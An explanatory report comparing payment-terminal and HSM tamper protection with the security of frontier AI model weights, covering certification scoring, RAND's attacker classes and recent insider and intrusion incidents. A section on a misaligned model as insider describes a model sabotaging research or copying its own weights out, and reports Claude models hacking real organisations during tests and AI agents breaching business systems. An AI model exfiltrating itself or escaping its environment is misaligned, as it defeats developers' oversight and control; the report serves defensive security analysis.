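# What tamper-evident payment hardware teaches about securing frontier model weights

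## What payment terminals and security modules protect

Payment terminals and hardware security modules are computers designed to keep secrets from people who have physical access to them. A payment terminal is the device in a shop that reads a card and takes the customer's PIN. Technical standards also call it a point-of-interaction (POI) device or a PIN entry device (PED). A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Laboratories have certified such devices against physical attack for decades, but researchers and criminals have defeated certified models.

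AI developers now have a similar problem. The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers keep the weights of their most capable models, known as frontier models, on datacenter machines that other people build, deliver, repair and operate.

### One card payment, from the shop to the bank

When a customer puts a chip card into a terminal and types a four-digit PIN, the terminal handles the PIN, the card details (the account number, often with a name and expiry date) and the keys that encrypt the PIN before it leaves the shop.

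The chip first sends the card details to the terminal. What happens to the PIN depends on which device checks it. In the British system that Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) examined in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, the terminal sent the PIN to the chip, which verified it, so the PIN didn't need to go any further. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, by the same researchers, explains that British banks had chosen cards that exchanged both the PIN and the card details with the terminal unencrypted.

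Elsewhere, the customer's bank checks the PIN, so the PIN has to travel further. *Reducing HSM Reliance in Payments through Proxy Re-Encryption* (Gaddam, Luykx and colleagues, 2021) describes how the terminal encrypts the PIN and sends it to a payment gateway, a company that forwards payments for shops. From there it goes to the merchant's bank (the acquirer), then to a card network such as Visa, and finally to the bank that issued the card (the issuer). Each company shares secret keys only with its neighbours on this route, so to forward the PIN it has to decrypt it with one key and encrypt it again with another. The industry calls this PIN translation and does it inside HSMs.

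The relay exists because there are too many banks to connect directly. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who worked on cash machine networks in the 1980s, points out in *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020) that 20,000 banks could not feasibly exchange keys with one another, which would take nearly 200 million pairings. Each bank instead connects to a network, whose HSMs translate the traffic.

| Stage | PIN | Card details | Keys at this stage | What guards the PIN and keys |
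|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Typed in, then encrypted | Pass from the chip to the terminal | A key shared with the gateway | Secure parts of the payment terminal |
| Payment gateway | Readable only during translation | Travel with the payment request | One key shared with the terminal, one with the merchant's bank | HSM |
| Merchant's bank | Readable only during translation | Travel with the payment request | One key shared with the gateway, one with the card network | HSM |
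| Card network | Readable only during translation | Travel with the payment request | One key shared with the merchant's bank, one with the issuer | HSM |
| Customer's bank | Decrypted and checked | Identify the account to charge | A key shared with the network, and the key for checking PINs | HSM |

One PIN is therefore briefly readable in five devices that may have five different owners. Gaddam and colleagues timed the HSM operations at a little over 900 microseconds each.

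Card details get weaker protection than PINs. The international standard for these devices, ISO's *Financial services* (2024), requires the parts of a terminal that handle the PIN, taken together, to meet the requirements for a secure cryptographic device. It only recommends this for the parts that process the card number, although local regulations can go further. The card number is hard to treat as a secret because every company on the route needs it to know where to send the payment.

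Some keys would do more damage than others if stolen. Many terminals use derived unique key per transaction (DUKPT), in which the terminal encrypts each PIN under a fresh key and keeps nothing that would reveal earlier keys. The HSM at the receiving end holds a base key, which it uses with non-secret data sent with each payment to compute the transaction keys of a large number of terminals. A thief with the base key could therefore attack payments from all of those terminals, while a thief who extracted one terminal's current keys could attack only that terminal's payments.

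### Why a bank keeps its master keys in an HSM

The key for checking PINs is even more valuable, and a method that IBM developed shows why. The bank encrypts the customer's account number under a secret PIN key, converts the result to decimal digits and takes the first four as the customer's "natural" PIN. In the example that Anderson works through, those digits are 0224. The customer would rather have 6789, so the bank records the difference between the two, digit by digit, as an offset of 6565. Adding the offset to the natural PIN, without carrying, gives the chosen PIN:

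0224 + 6565 → 6789

Early bank cards carried both the account number and the offset, so neither is secret, and the security of the PINs depends on the PIN key. Anyone who has that key can work out the PIN of any card the bank has issued if they can read its account number and offset.

On an ordinary server, administrators could copy a bank's secret keys. Banks wanted protection from their own staff as well as from outsiders, and Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005), in *Cryptographic processors*, trace the first commercial hardware security module (HSM), the IBM 3848, to this need. An HSM accepts a limited set of commands. A bank employee can use one to check whether an encrypted PIN is correct for a given account, and the HSM returns yes or no. No command should let the employee discover the PIN of every account.

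Banks add dual control, a rule that a sensitive action needs at least two authorised people. To set up a cash machine, for example, a bank prints the machine's master key as two components, neither of which alone reveals anything about the key. Two people carry the components to the branch, and the machine combines them. Keys between a bank and a card network require three people.

A master key, in the narrow sense, is the key at the top of a hierarchy. It encrypts other keys, which encrypt PINs and messages. The bank needs much less secure hardware this way, because it can store the lower keys in encrypted form on ordinary disks and keep only the master key inside the HSM. But this also means that a very small secret, 16 bytes for a modern 128-bit key, protects everything else.

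Engineers in the 1980s most feared that a repairman would obtain a bank's PIN key and force the bank to reissue millions of cards. Anderson reports that something close to this happened at Postbank in South Africa. In December 2017, during a datacenter move, someone copied a key without having to defeat an HSM, because the bank was keeping the key on a laptop. Thieves then stole 56 million rand (about $3.4 million) in 56,000 transactions, mostly from poor pensioners who received state benefits on their cards. The central bank ordered Postbank to replace all 12 million of its cards, which cost about a billion rand ($60 million), roughly 18 times the amount stolen.

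### Tamper protection, zeroization and the security boundary

Storing keys in a hardware device helps only if the device can withstand an attacker who has physical possession of it and the tools to open it. Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection, and a payment device usually combines them.

A tamper-evident device is built so that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. The foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle is one example. The seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the bottle, and it is useful only if someone checks it.

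A tamper-resistant device is physically hard to break into. A hardened steel bicycle lock, for example, takes a thief time and effort to break, but it does not react to the attempt.

A tamper-responsive device senses interference and acts on it. Clothes shops use a crude version, the ink tag. If a thief forces the tag, it bursts and ruins the coat, leaving the thief with nothing worth having.

When payment hardware detects tampering, it usually erases its secret data, a response called zeroization. The IBM 3848 sat in a steel cabinet with switches that erased the key memory whenever anyone opened the door. Its descendant, the IBM 4758, was a card that plugged into a server, with a sensor mesh around the electronics instead of door switches. Under NIST's glossary entry *zeroization*, no information about the destroyed key's value can be recoverable afterwards, so ordinary file deletion would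 not count.

The PCI Security Standards Council, the card industry's standards body, requires HSMs to actively respond to tampering by erasing their keys (zeroization). Its *PTS HSM Technical FAQs* (2021) make an exception for keys that never encrypt data or authenticate anything. The rule for terminals has recently become slightly looser. Malone (2025), in *Just Published*, describes a revision that allows some keys to survive tampering if an attacker would have to destroy the processor to extract them. The system must also use forward secrecy, which means that a stolen key does not unlock earlier messages.

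Erasing a key is reasonable because the owner can restore it. ISO provides for backups in which one HSM copies its keys to another over an encrypted channel that the owner has set up in advance. A false alarm then causes the bank some downtime and requires a visit from the people authorised to reload the keys.

These protections apply only inside the security boundary, the area where secrets are supposed to be safe from an attacker. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021) define an HSM's boundary as a continuous perimeter around all the module's hardware and software. The boundary is harder to see in a payment terminal, which can include a keypad, a printer, card readers and communications equipment. ISO counts only certain components of the terminal, not the whole, as secure cryptographic devices, so the boundary runs somewhere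 inside the case. Data that leaves the boundary unencrypted is no longer protected.

Neither standards body guarantees that the boundary will withstand attack. ISO calls it unrealistic to describe any device as "tamper proof", since almost any device can be defeated with enough money, effort and skill. An acceptable device deters the attacks its designers consider feasible, given what an attack costs and how much money the attacker could make from it. The PCI Security Standards Council likewise aims to reduce the likelihood of fraud and limit its consequences rather than eliminate it. Its laboratories give attacks a points score for difficulty, called attack potential. The council also notes that HSMs are typically kept in secure rooms under additional procedures, so the device itself is rarely the only defence. A terminal on a shop counter gets much less protection from its surroundings.

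The council published a new version of the HSM requirements in May 2026. Its announcement, *PCI SSC Publishes PCI PTS HSM v5.0*, puts much of its emphasis on cloud HSMs that several customers share. These HSMs must keep customers strictly separate and be able to erase a single customer's keys.

### What model weights are, and where they sit

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and arranged in "massive matrices" (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by the weights. Training and answering both run on AI accelerators, which are specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs).

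Developers of closed frontier models seldom publish how large their models are, but Ling-2.6-1T, the model discussed in LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), gives an idea of the scale. It has about a trillion weights stored at eight bits each, which take up roughly a terabyte, as much space as about 60 billion 128-bit keys.

Data of this size passes through several places. A copy sits in storage, and when operators start the model, the weights travel through the servers into the accelerators' own memory. A very large model is usually split over several accelerators, and in some arrangements these also send pieces of the weights to each other over the links between chips as they work. In 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were also still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into the datacenter.

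Once the weights are in accelerator memory, operators have good reason to leave them there. Loading Ling-2.6-1T took about 495 seconds. LMSYS cut this to 0.63 seconds with a program that keeps the weights in GPU memory while the rest of the system crashes and restarts. This suits busy services, but it keeps the secret loaded and ready to use for as long as possible, which is the opposite of what an HSM designer would want.

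Encryption helps protect the stored copy of the weights and can help protect the links, but the weights must still be decrypted before use because an accelerator cannot do its multiplications on ordinary encrypted data. Schemes for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are much slower. PINs are easier in this respect because a company in the middle of the payment route does not need to know the PIN, only to pass it on under a different key. Gaddam and colleagues showed that the company could do this mathematically, without decrypting the PIN or using an HSM. The closest equivalent for weights is confidential computing, which uses processor features to isolate and encrypt a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, this became possible on GPUs only in 2023.

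The likely thief is also different. Payment standards are designed to stop criminals who want to make a profit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a scale for protecting weights that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2024. SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public. Such a state may be willing to spend far more on stealing weights than they would sell for on a black market.

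The payment industry's experience is relevant to AI developers because they, like banks, have to trust equipment that passes through other people's hands and have to worry about their own staff. But its methods can't simply be copied into a datacenter, because much of what protects a bank's master key depends on the key being tiny, staying inside one box and being easy to reload after an alarm. Each protection therefore has to be judged by whether it would still work for a terabyte of weights in constant use across many chips.

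## How stealing weights differs from stealing PINs and keys

A protection for PINs and keys may or may not suit weights, depending partly on who wants to steal them and what happens if the thief succeeds. Weights attract stronger attackers than PINs and keys do, and the owner of stolen weights can't undo the theft. But weights are harder to steal in that they are much larger than a key and are usually kept somewhere more secure than a shop counter.

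### Criminals who need a profit, and states that don't

People who steal card details and PINs want money, so an attack makes sense to them only if

number of cards × average amount taken per card > cost of the attack

A payment device only has to make attacks cost more than they bring in, and the bank can help by capping withdrawals and blocking cards. Turning stolen PINs and keys into money is also slow and visible. The Postbank thieves needed tens of thousands of transactions, and each one gave the bank a chance to notice.

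This calculation doesn't constrain a state that wants a model for its own use. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, roughly 300 times what the Postbank thieves stole. The attackers can also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades.

The draft is mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research. At that stage, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. A rival state might want the model for itself, or only want to stop the company from having it. Payment fraudsters gain nothing by setting off a terminal's alarm and erasing its keys, but a saboteur might gain from doing the same to the hardware that protects a model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore aim to keep models intact and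 available as well as secret.

The five security levels come from RAND (2024), whose report on securing model weights drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND sorted attackers by resources into five classes, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each class can do everything the classes below it can. OC3 includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, while OC5 covers the best-resourced state operations. Each security level is the protection a developer needs against the attacker class with the same number.

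To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

| Category | Attack vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not yet patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up access |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in a security product |
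| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an extra, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating the model by training another on its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Penetrating hardware security |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through services or equipment the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

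Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed with each vector. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. A countermeasure belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it is meant to stop. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a developer worried about attacks by states needs to defend against them.

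Of the 38 vectors, penetrating hardware security is the closest match to what payment laboratories test when they try to open a terminal. A developer with perfectly tamper-resistant accelerators would still have to deal with the other 37. The list doesn't weight vectors by how often attackers use them, so the count doesn't show that hardware attacks are unimportant.

The estimates are least certain for states, the attackers that matter most to SL5. RAND's experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker, and their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. RAND suspects the estimates are too low, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

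Even so, a billion-dollar operation would be a major commitment. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020, so one such operation would use over a quarter of that year's budget, although a state could spread the cost over several years. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations on this scale, but a company's model might be one of the few targets worth it.

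States also pay less for each attack than the usual cost estimates suggest. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a way of breaking into a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one and uses it against ten targets has spent $50,000 per target, and using it again costs very little. Criminals can reuse tools too, but states routinely maintain collections of them.

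### Fraud builds up, but a copied model is lost at once

Card fraud usually consists of many small losses. A bank can refund the customers affected, block their cards and absorb the cost. Even when a thief has a key that exposes millions of cards, turning it into money takes time, so the eventual loss is roughly

money stolen per day × days until the bank replaces the key

If the bank discovers the theft in half the time, it loses about half as much. This is why tamper-evident seals are useful in payments. An inspector who finds a broken seal a week late can still prevent the fraud that would have happened in the second week.

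With weights, nearly all the damage is done once the thief has copied them. The thief can then run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor its use, block harmful requests or switch it off. According to RAND, the only other things the thief needs are enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal.

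Running a model is also cheap compared with making one. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. At that price, a thief could have generated more than 11 trillion words for what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. These figures date from 2024 and describe older models, but they show how much of the developer's investment a thief avoids paying.

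Replacing a stolen payment key can be expensive, but it works. Postbank's new cards cost it roughly $5 each, and the old ones were then useless to the thieves. A developer whose weights are stolen can change its passwords, replace its servers and train a better model, but the stolen copy will still run.

RAND knows of one leading model whose weights leaked, and possibly a second. It cites press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither company could withdraw the copies already in circulation.

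A stolen model does lose some value as better ones appear, so a thief who wanted to sell access would have to recover the cost of the theft before the model became outdated. This loss of value helps the defender less in the situation the SL5 draft focuses on most, because a thief could use a model that can do AI research to build its successors.

Evidence of tampering is therefore less useful for weights than for keys, unless someone finds it before the copying is complete. A developer that finds a compromised server can still remove it before loading the next model, a government can prepare for a rival having the stolen model, and an employee who expects to be identified may decide not to steal the weights. However, RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

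### Shop counters and guarded buildings

Terminals have to work in unguarded places. Customers handle them all day, staff are alone with them after closing time, and the bank that depends on them may never see them. This is why so much of their protection has to be inside the case.

The payment industry limits the damage from a compromised terminal by storing its most valuable secrets, the base keys that cover many terminals, in hardware security modules (HSMs). The devices that are easiest to reach therefore hold the least valuable keys.

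AI developers can keep every accelerator in a guarded building, but they can't divide up the secret in the same way. Each group of accelerators that runs a model needs all of its weights, so a developer that adds groups to serve more users also adds complete copies, and a thief needs only one. Copies made for convenience are a particular problem, as they were at Postbank, where the thief copied a key that was outside the hardware meant to protect it. A guarded datacenter doesn't protect weights on a researcher's computer.

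Guards and locked doors also matter more for protecting weights than for protecting keys in an HSM. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing features are meant to resist. An owner therefore can't assume these features will keep the weights secret from an intruder who reaches the machine. But RAND's list of attacks also includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which ordinary security guards could not be expected to stop.

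The size of the weights is one advantage for the defender. A person can write a 16-byte key on a piece of paper, while a terabyte of weights has to leave over a network or on a storage device. RAND expects this to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, and the SL5 draft limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

### Attackers who already have access

Both industries need to protect their hardware from the people who control it as well as from strangers. A merchant may attack the payment terminal they control, and they have plenty of time alone with it. The customer sees a normal-looking device and has no practical way to check what is inside.

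An AI developer that rents computers from another company can be in the customer's position. The owner of the hardware decides who enters the building and who repairs the machines, and its staff may be able to reach a server without breaking in. Confidential computing is supposed to let the developer use the machines without trusting their operator, but an operator with physical access is harder to defend against than one with only an administrator's password.

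RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Attackers can bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own people hired. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries where intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. In that case the insider may be acting under orders, and the company may be unable to refuse.

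Banks reduce the risk from staff by dividing keys between people. The SL5 draft similarly requires at least two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. It also sorts staff into five levels by access, with stricter background checks and closer monitoring at the higher levels. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough against the opponent they describe, and leave open whether governments would have to help, for example by sharing information.

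Dual control is easier to arrange for a master key than for weights in daily use, because bank staff rarely need to handle the key's components, while AI researchers and engineers work with models all the time. But RAND observes that most of this work doesn't require unrestricted read access to all the weights. Developers can therefore let staff use a model through interfaces that prevent them from copying it, much as an HSM lets bank staff check a PIN without seeing the key.

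### When the model itself is the insider

Thiergart and colleagues add another kind of insider, a misaligned model, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. The SL5 draft covers the possibility that such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights outside the developer's control. Payment security has no equivalent because a PIN or a key can't do anything by itself.

Sensors that detect someone opening a case would not stop a model from sending its own weights out through a permitted connection. The model already runs inside the security boundary, so nobody would need to touch the hardware. The relevant protections restrict what the model can do and what can leave the network.

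The draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, on the expectation that many defences against states will work against models too. But its design does place systems with direct access to protected weights in an isolated network segment, the Weight Enclave, where only approved and signed code can run. Research experiments conducted by AI models run in confined environments outside that segment.

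According to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during the company's own tests. These incidents did not involve a model stealing its own weights, but they make it harder to assume that a model will stay within the environment its developers set up.

### Two incidents in October 2026

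Two cases from October 2026 involved frontier AI companies and people with some form of permitted access. Neither case is known to have exposed weights, and neither required anyone to open a server or an accelerator.

The first took place at OpenAI, where the company found an audio recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who was not authorized to use the room, near it about six times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television.

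Police arrested Alfozan on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Officials said the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, but the criminal complaint includes nothing about what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

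The theory that he was spying for a state has weakened since then. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that in October a judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On November 24 the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

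If the allegation is true, the case supports the concern about insiders, since guarding an office does little to stop someone with a staff pass. But a microphone is a poor tool for stealing weights. At ten bytes per second, a person could read out a 128-bit key in under two seconds, but a terabyte would take more than 3,000 years. A recorder could still pick up research ideas, which the SL5 draft also aims to protect, or details that help with a later attack. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, so it could come up in a meeting.

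The second case began as an authorised security test. Cathedral, a startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. Cathedral says the agents got in within 12 hours through third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Chowdhary reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages discussing Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral's draft report argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations.

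Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the startup never reached customer conversations, source code or weights. Anthropic also disputed the 12-hour story. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. Anthropic accused the startup of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have a reason to present the result in their own favor, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

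Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's invitation and took a position between them. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that he considered the findings significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although many companies struggle with the same problem.

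Cathedral had nothing like the 1,000 experts and years of preparation described in the SL5 draft. Its success shows that a developer also has to stop attacks that need far fewer resources, which may bypass its strongest defences as the Postbank thief did. It doesn't show that Cathedral could have reached the weights the same way. But the information Cathedral found could help a more serious attacker, for example by showing which employees work on the most advanced models and what they are paid.

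Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. A bank that responded to card fraud that quickly would prevent most of the possible loss. A same-day response to weight theft might be too late, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

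## How certification puts a price on an attack

Payment laboratories assume that someone with enough time and money could open any device, so they measure how hard it would be. They score each attack in points, called attack potential, based on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A device passes if even the easiest attack the laboratory finds reaches the minimum score in the standard. An older Visa rule instead set a minimum attack cost of $25,000 per device.

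### What earns points

Laboratories that test for the PCI Security Standards Council take their scoring tables from the test documents that accompany its standards. The EU's cybersecurity agency has a similar table for other hardened devices, including HSMs. Its points may differ from the council's, but the method is much the same. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) scores six factors:

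| Factor | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Points for finding the attack | Points for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | Over a month | 0–5 | 0–7 |
| Expertise | Layman | Experts in several fields | 0–5 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public information | Sensitive design details | 0–3 | 0–4 |
| Samples | One device without its final software | One fully working device | 1–4 | 1–4 |
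| Equipment | None | Several kinds of custom-made equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Window of opportunity | No risk of detection | A week or more of access, at risk of detection | 0–4 | 0–5 |

A device scores extra points if an attacker needs several samples. Needing two samples multiplies the sample points by 1.5, and needing more than ten multiplies them by five.

Other rules keep laboratories from inflating the score. Laboratories must rate the attack as a whole, because rating each step separately would count the same tools and skills several times. A month means 180 working hours, and unattended computer time counts for only a third. An attack is complete only when the attacker reaches something worth protecting, so opening the case isn't enough.

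### Finding an attack and repeating it

The first phase, identification, covers everything needed to work out an attack and show that it succeeds, including building any special equipment. It produces a script, a set of step-by-step instructions.

In the second phase, exploitation ("initial exploitation" in the PCI standards), someone uses the script against another device of the same model. ENISA assumes that the second attacker is a different person who benefits from everything the first one learned. Exploitation may therefore take less time and skill than identification. The laboratory adds the points for both phases to get the total.

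Most kinds of effort earn more points in exploitation (repeating the attack on another device) than in identification (finding the attack). More than a month of work, for example, earns seven points in exploitation but only five in identification. The scoring therefore favours defences that slow down every repetition.

### What a terminal has to score

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements, v6.1* (2022) set two minimum scores for many attacks on terminals, one for the total and one for exploitation alone:

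| What the attacker tries to do | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the keys that protect PINs by penetrating the device | 35 | 15 |
| Plant a bug in the keypad to record PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Extract the keys that protect card details by penetrating the device | 26 | 13 |
| Modify the chip-card reader to get at sensitive data | 20 | 10 |
| Change the screen prompts so that customers type a PIN when the terminal won't encrypt it | 18 | 9 |
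| Get at card details from the magnetic stripe or a contactless card | 16 | 8 |

The minimum scores broadly follow the value of what the attacker could get, with PIN keys needing the most protection and card details the least. A chip-card reader approved as a separate component for handling PINs has to reach 26 and 13 instead of 20 and 10. This minimum is not new, since the accounting firm Grant Thornton gives the same figures in its comparison of earlier versions.

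The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS POI Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 6* (2022) state that every device must detect penetration and erase its keys. The council would therefore reject a card reader that had only tamper-resistant and tamper-evident features, even if it exceeded every minimum score.

### An attack that scores 27 and still fails the device

Suppose that a laboratory finds a way to plant a bug in a terminal's keypad. This example is invented and uses ENISA's points:

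| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Carrying it out | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Up to a day | 2 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 5 | One proficient person | 1 |
| Knowledge | Restricted specifications | 2 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 |
| Samples | Two functional devices | 3 | One fully working device | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Standard | 2 |
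| Window of opportunity | No risk of detection | 0 | No risk of detection | 0 |
| **Total** | | **18** | | **9** |

The total is above the minimum for keypads, but the exploitation score is too low:

18 + 9 = 27, and 27 ≥ 26

9 < 13

The terminal therefore fails. A team of experts would need more than a month to develop this attack, but then one reasonably skilled person could bug a terminal in a day by following their instructions. A merchant could easily spend that long alone with the terminal after closing time.

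The second minimum protects a fleet, the thousands of identical terminals that a manufacturer sells. Criminals can spread the cost of finding an attack over every terminal they use it on:

average cost per terminal = cost of finding the attack ÷ number of terminals + cost of each repetition

Points don't convert into money, but invented prices show the effect:

| | Hard to find, easy to repeat | Easier to find, hard to repeat |
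|---|---|---|
| Finding the attack | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Each repetition | $900 | $5,000 |
| Average cost for one terminal | $180,900 | $105,000 |
| Average cost for 100 terminals | $2,700 | $6,000 |

A criminal who wants to bug 100 terminals would choose the attack that is easy to repeat, even though it costs far more to find. Someone who looks only at the total score could miss this danger.

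### Version 7.0 and keys that survive an alarm

The council published version 7.0 of the terminal requirements in May 2025, changing 59 requirements and adding 23 pieces of guidance. Malone describes only some of the changes and doesn't mention any new minimum scores, so the figures above, which are from version 6.1, may be out of date. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025) gave manufacturers a 12-month overlap between the two versions to adjust their designs.

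This version was also the first to allow keys to survive tampering, but only if extracting a key would destroy the processor and the system uses forward secrecy.

This makes sense for a payment terminal. A thief who destroys the processor can't put the terminal back on the shop counter to collect more PINs. The key doesn't decrypt earlier payments either, so the thief gains very little for a lot of effort.

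The same allowance would be dangerous for weights. An accelerator costs little compared with a frontier model, so a thief would be willing to destroy one to get the weights inside it. Forward secrecy doesn't help either, because the weights are the secret the thief wants.

Another exception is more useful to AI developers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS HSM Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 4.0* (2021) covers an HSM that stores most of its keys in encrypted form and keeps the key that unlocks them in its secure processor, so that after an alarm it has to erase only that key. A developer could protect a stored copy of the weights the same way, by erasing a 16-byte key instead of a terabyte of data. This wouldn't protect weights that an accelerator has already decrypted for use.

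### When one theft is enough

A thief who wants a model's weights may need an attack to work only once. The thief then can't spread the cost of finding the attack over many targets, which removes most of the original reason for scoring exploitation separately. At the invented prices above, a single theft costs $180,900 if the attack is hard to find and $105,000 if it is hard to repeat. A developer worried only about that theft would prefer the device whose attack is hard to find, even though the PCI rules are more likely to reject it.

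The exploitation score still matters, partly because several AI companies may use the same type of accelerator. A state that has paid for an attack could use it again against another company, or against the same company's next AI model.

The score also measures how much an attacker would have to do near the real target. An attacker can buy a commercial accelerator and practise on it privately for as long as necessary, but the final attack has to take place on a machine that holds the weights, probably in a guarded building. A bribed technician might manage an attack that takes less than an hour, while a week's work with specialised equipment would be much harder to hide. A high exploitation score would therefore mean that guards and inspectors have more time to notice the attack.

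ENISA allows a laboratory to disregard an attack that takes longer than the secret stays useful. An attack that needs two weeks is no threat to a key that a bank changes every week, but model weights stay valuable for much longer.

A more basic problem is that the scale is too coarse to describe the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. The top time rating begins at just over 180 working hours. The attacker in the SL5 draft has 1,000 experts working for years, and one year of their work is about 2.2 million hours. In the identification phase, that year of work would earn the same five points as an attack that took just over 180 hours.

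The highest category of resistance on ENISA's scale also starts at 35 points, although an attack can score up to 62 with only one sample in each phase. A device with 35 points would be a serious obstacle for most criminals, but we can infer very little from the score about how long it would resist a state.

### HSMs and the rooms that protect them

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements, v4.0* (2021) set the same minimum scores for HSMs as for terminals, even though HSMs hold more valuable secrets. Extracting a key by penetrating the HSM must score at least 35, with at least 15 for exploitation. Defeating the tamper protection to reach sensitive areas inside must score at least 26, with at least 13 for exploitation.

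Some of an HSM's extra protection comes from the room it is kept in. A manufacturer can declare that an HSM is only for use in a controlled environment, as defined in ISO 13491, the international standard for payment security devices. The laboratory can then exclude attack techniques that the room's controls would prevent, so the HSM itself may need less protection.

The laboratory must still describe the whole attack, mark the steps that the room would prevent, and say that the attack would be feasible elsewhere. The council's website lists the restriction, and a bank that uses the HSM somewhere less secure loses the benefit of the approval.

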